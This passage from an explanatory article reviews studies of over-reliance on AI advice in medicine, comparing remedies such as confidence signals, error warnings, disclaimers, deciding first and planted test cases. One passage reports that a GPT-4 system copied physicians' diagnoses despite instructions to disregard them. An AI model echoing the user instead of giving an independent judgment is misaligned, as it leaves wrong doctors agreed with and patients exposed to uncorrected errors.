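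The traffic light that Qazi and colleagues call a nudge is more like a second opinion from three other machines. If it is reliable, a hospital could have the software withhold any recommendation with a red light, so the safeguard wouldn't depend on physicians' vigilance. If it isn't reliable enough for that, physicians need to know how often a green light is wrong.

The size of the benefit is encouraging but uncertain. Planted errors lowered scores by about 14 points in the team's earlier trial, but the gain of 7.6 doesn't necessarily mean that about half of that loss was recovered, because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and may have differed in other ways. According to the registration, the most accurate leading diagnosis earned 18 points and a correct next step earned one, so the score depended heavily on the final diagnosis. An average over all six vignettes also doesn't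 show whether physicians rejected more of the wrong advice, accepted more of the right advice, or both.

### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

Telling people the error rate takes far fewer resources than running a panel of extra models. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this approach on members of the public, using an invented disease. In the first of three experiments, 175 students classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A pretend AI gave advice on 60 pictures and was wrong about ten of them, all with the same mixture of cells. The students then classified more pictures without AI.

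| What students read about the AI | Errors on the misleading type of picture, with AI | Errors on the same type, after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |

Students who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than those who read nothing about accuracy, although the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy, but their evidence is weak because the difference between the two wordings could easily be due to chance.

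The warning had no obvious downside, since students in all three groups did about equally well on pictures where the AI was right. But the task was easy enough for most people to do alone, so they had little need for correct advice. In a harder task, a warning might lead people to reject advice that would have helped them.

Warnings also gave only partial protection. In the third experiment, people who were warned still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

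Students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than the other groups' estimates. Yet they followed its bad advice most often, so knowing the average error rate evidently wasn't enough to prevent this. The AI was always wrong about one type of picture and right about all the others, so a warning about that type would probably have helped more.

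### Warnings for the public

Chatbots can warn users with a disclaimer, such as a statement that the software isn't a doctor, or with a referral, which tells them to see one. Research on how often chatbots give warnings seems contradictory unless the two types are counted separately.

Disclaimers have become rare in LLMs' answers to health questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 such questions to LLMs released between 2022 and 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. The paper reports a similar fall, to 1.05%, for questions about medical images. That figure looks too low, because the paper's results for each model imply an average of about 10%, with nearly all the disclaimers coming from Google's Gemini.

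LLMs still commonly advise people to consult a professional. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 questions from real patients to four LLMs and found that 97% of the answers gave this advice, more strongly when the problem was more urgent. In a larger and newer audit of mental health answers, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models and found that 85% advised consulting a professional, while 11% included a disclaimer. A lower referral rate is to be expected here, since a third of the questions were written as if by a clinician asking about a patient.

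The loss of disclaimers may matter less than it seems. A disclaimer that appears with every answer doesn't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one, and disclaimers that appear only sometimes may not help either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation, across ten invented cases, between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

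People may also stop noticing warnings they see all the time. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) calls this warning fatigue, and suggests that some users may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more. Referrals can cause the same fatigue if chatbots give them too freely. About a third of the patients in Reis's sample had problems for which self-care was enough at first, but three of the four models usually told even these patients to see a professional. Someone who often gets this advice for minor complaints could start to ignore it, even when they are having a heart attack.

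There is little good evidence on whether disclaimers change what people do. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and rashes. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. But the conversations with disclaimers also differed from the others in several ways, including accuracy and confidence, so this was a weak test.

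Laypeople in the same survey seemed slightly better at judging advice than those in Shekar's experiment. Depending on the conversation, 62% to 87% of participants agreed that accurate advice was accurate, while 11% to 36% agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate. However, the researchers decided themselves which advice was accurate, and no clinician checked.

The man with double vision might have found a more specific warning harder to ignore than ChatGPT's advice to tell his doctor. From "Call an ambulance if this happens again, because it could be a stroke", he would have known what to watch for, what to do and why. Chatbots could reserve such warnings for dangerous symptoms, and tell someone with a mild cold that they probably don't need to see a doctor.

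### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A clinician who decides before seeing the AI's answer makes that first decision without its influence, keeps practising the skill, and leaves a record that shows when they changed their mind. But in Pesapane's small mammogram experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often whether they saw it before or after their first reading.

A larger trial found little difference in overall performance between physicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own and those who saw it afterwards. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), asked 70 US physicians to diagnose vignettes with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Those who answered first used ordinary reference sources, then pasted their answers into the system. In both groups, the system could then compare the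 two analyses, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This isn't surprising, because the AI was usually better than the physicians, so following it helped them. Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so the trial can't show whether deciding first protects physicians when the AI is wrong.

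Because the second-opinion group recorded their first answers, the trial shows how often the AI did harm. In these vignettes, it clearly helped more than it harmed. The group's scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and all but one of the falls were by a single point out of four.

The trial also suggested that an AI's second opinion may not be independent. The AI seemed to copy the physicians, despite instructions to disregard their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them first, but in only 3% when it had given its own analysis first. A doctor who is wrong may therefore receive agreement instead of a correction. The obvious remedy is for the doctor to write down an answer but withhold it until the AI has produced its own.

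Everett and colleagues credit their system's design for the improvement, because an earlier trial with the same vignettes found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. They may be right, but experience with AI could explain part of the difference, since 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs.

Everett and colleagues found that physicians who decided before consulting the AI took 92 seconds longer per case, or about 15% more time. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, that would add half an hour. The comparison excludes six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. All six were in the group that had to decide first, and some had pasted in only the vignette without their own answers. Busy doctors would probably take the same shortcut more often.

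### AI as critic

Another way to keep clinicians thinking is to have the AI comment on their work instead of doing it for them. Clinicians at Penda Health in Nairobi seem to have learned from a tool that did this, AI Consult. Its most serious warnings were red. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that among clinicians who saw the warnings, the share of visits with a red warning in the tool's first assessment fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% at the end. Among clinicians who didn't see them, it stayed between 45% and 50%.

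This is close to the opposite of deskilling, because the clinicians made fewer apparent mistakes before the AI had given any advice. However, a mistake was whatever the AI flagged, so the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that it wouldn't flag. They also knew that it was still checking for errors. Testing them on days without the AI would show whether they had become better clinicians. The improvement also faded towards the end among the clinicians who left the most red warnings unresolved.

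An AI critic can also give bad advice, and clinicians in the African primary care records often followed it even though they had already written their own notes. Using a critic saves little time, because the clinician still has to do the whole job first.

### Pauses and easier checks

Some researchers have tried to slow people down when they use AI. One example given in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is "cognitive forcing", which means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Another is "evaluative AI", which presents the evidence for and against several options and leaves the person to choose.

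In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested cognitive forcing on about 200 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and others had to decide first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. But people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Doctors make more important decisions than these participants did, but they are busier. A 30-second wait before each of 100 drafts would take 50 minutes, and a doctor could spend that time reading email instead of thinking about the case.

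Making checks easier may be better than making people wait. Explanations often fail to prevent over-reliance, but *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that they help when they make it easier to verify an answer than to accept it blindly. An AI scribe could, for example, link each sentence of a note to the moment in the recording when the patient said it. In the earlier example, the GP's software was wrong in 2% of drafts. If links cut each check from two minutes to 30 seconds and the GP still caught half of the errors, a check would be worthwhile when an error would do at least 50 minutes' worth of harm, rather than 200.

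### Unaided practice and planted test cases

Regular work without AI might preserve clinicians' skills. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The colonoscopy studies provide some indirect evidence, though none was designed to test scheduled practice. Doctors in the Polish and Japanese studies all kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, but only the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell. Doing some work without AI therefore doesn't always prevent a decline, and it may not explain why the Japanese doctors' detection didn't fall.

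If AI improves care, patients get worse care when doctors practise on them without it. In the earlier example, AI raised adenoma detection by eight percentage points, but dependence on it lowered doctors' detection without it by six points. Even if doing one colonoscopy in ten without AI fully preserved their skill, overall detection would fall by 0.8 points if the AI was always available for the rest. The practice would raise overall detection only if the AI was unavailable for more than about 12% of colonoscopies, and few hospitals would keep software that failed so often.

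The calculation leaves out some benefits of skill, such as noticing when the AI is wrong, but it still suggests that doctors should practise mainly on recordings, simulators and old scans, where no patient loses the AI's help. Trainees may be an exception, because they still have to acquire the skill and already work under supervision.

Planted test cases could keep clinicians alert to errors that are normally rare. Airport security software does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. A hospital could add old scans, which have known answers and deliberately wrong AI marks, to a radiologist's ordinary work. If the AI was wrong in 2% of cases, planting errors in another 2% would roughly double the number of errors the radiologist saw, and immediate feedback would show which planted errors they had missed.

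Medicine already uses test cases to assess people. Readers in Britain's breast screening programme judge sets of difficult mammograms with known answers through a national scheme called PERFORMS. The experiments by Dratsch, Taib and others show that faulty AI output can measure over-reliance in the same way. Those experiments didn't test whether seeing such cases regularly makes clinicians more careful with real patients.

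Hospitals would also need to keep test cases apart from real care. An error planted in a current patient's record could reach a pharmacist before anyone revealed it was a test. Old scans under invented names are safer.

### What greater caution costs

Any remedy that makes people reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more right advice. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a warning leads doctors to reject 60% of the wrong answers instead of 40%. If they then find the right answer themselves, the warning prevents ten errors. But if it also makes them reject ten more of the 950 right answers, just over 1%, the ten new errors cancel the benefit.

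Experiments can hide this problem because they include so many wrong answers. In Qazi's trial of the traffic light, half of the recommendations were wrong. A remedy that made physicians equally suspicious of every recommendation could raise their scores there and still do harm in a clinic where the AI was right 95% of the time. The traffic light is less likely to cause this problem than a general warning, since it can reassure physicians about good advice. Trials should still report separately how often people rejected correct and incorrect recommendations.

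There is evidence that excessive distrust is a danger. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use AI. In other studies, clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the system was performing about as well as expected. Teaching people about errors could cause the same reaction if it uses vivid examples without giving the true error rate.

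Alarm fatigue could undermine the traffic light too. Suppose that 2% of an AI's recommendations are wrong, and that the light turns red for 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. In 1,000 cases, the light would turn red correctly 18 times and falsely 98 times. About five in six red lights would be false alarms, and physicians might reasonably start to ignore them. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors. The best setting depends on how dangerous the errors are, so a hospital might want more red lights for drug doses than for the wording of a letter.

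| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General AI course | Trained physicians still did much worse with planted errors | Doesn't show which answers to doubt |
| Meeting errors in training | Far fewer omission errors at the first failure, among 23 engineering students | Helped only with the type of error they had met |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | 7.6 points higher among 72 physicians | The models behind the light may share the error |
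| Disclaimers and referrals | Mixed effects in a small survey | Often the same for good and bad answers |
| Deciding first | Overall scores similar to seeing the AI first, among 70 physicians | Takes longer, and the AI may copy the doctor's answer |
| AI as critic | Red warnings on first assessments fell from 45% to 35% of visits | The AI also defined the mistakes |
| Forced pauses | Less over-reliance among laypeople choosing ingredients | Unpopular, and people can wait without thinking |
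| Unaided practice | Conflicting, indirect evidence from colonoscopy | Patients lose the AI's help unless doctors practise on simulations |
| Planted test cases | Useful for measuring over-reliance | Could endanger patients if mixed with real records |
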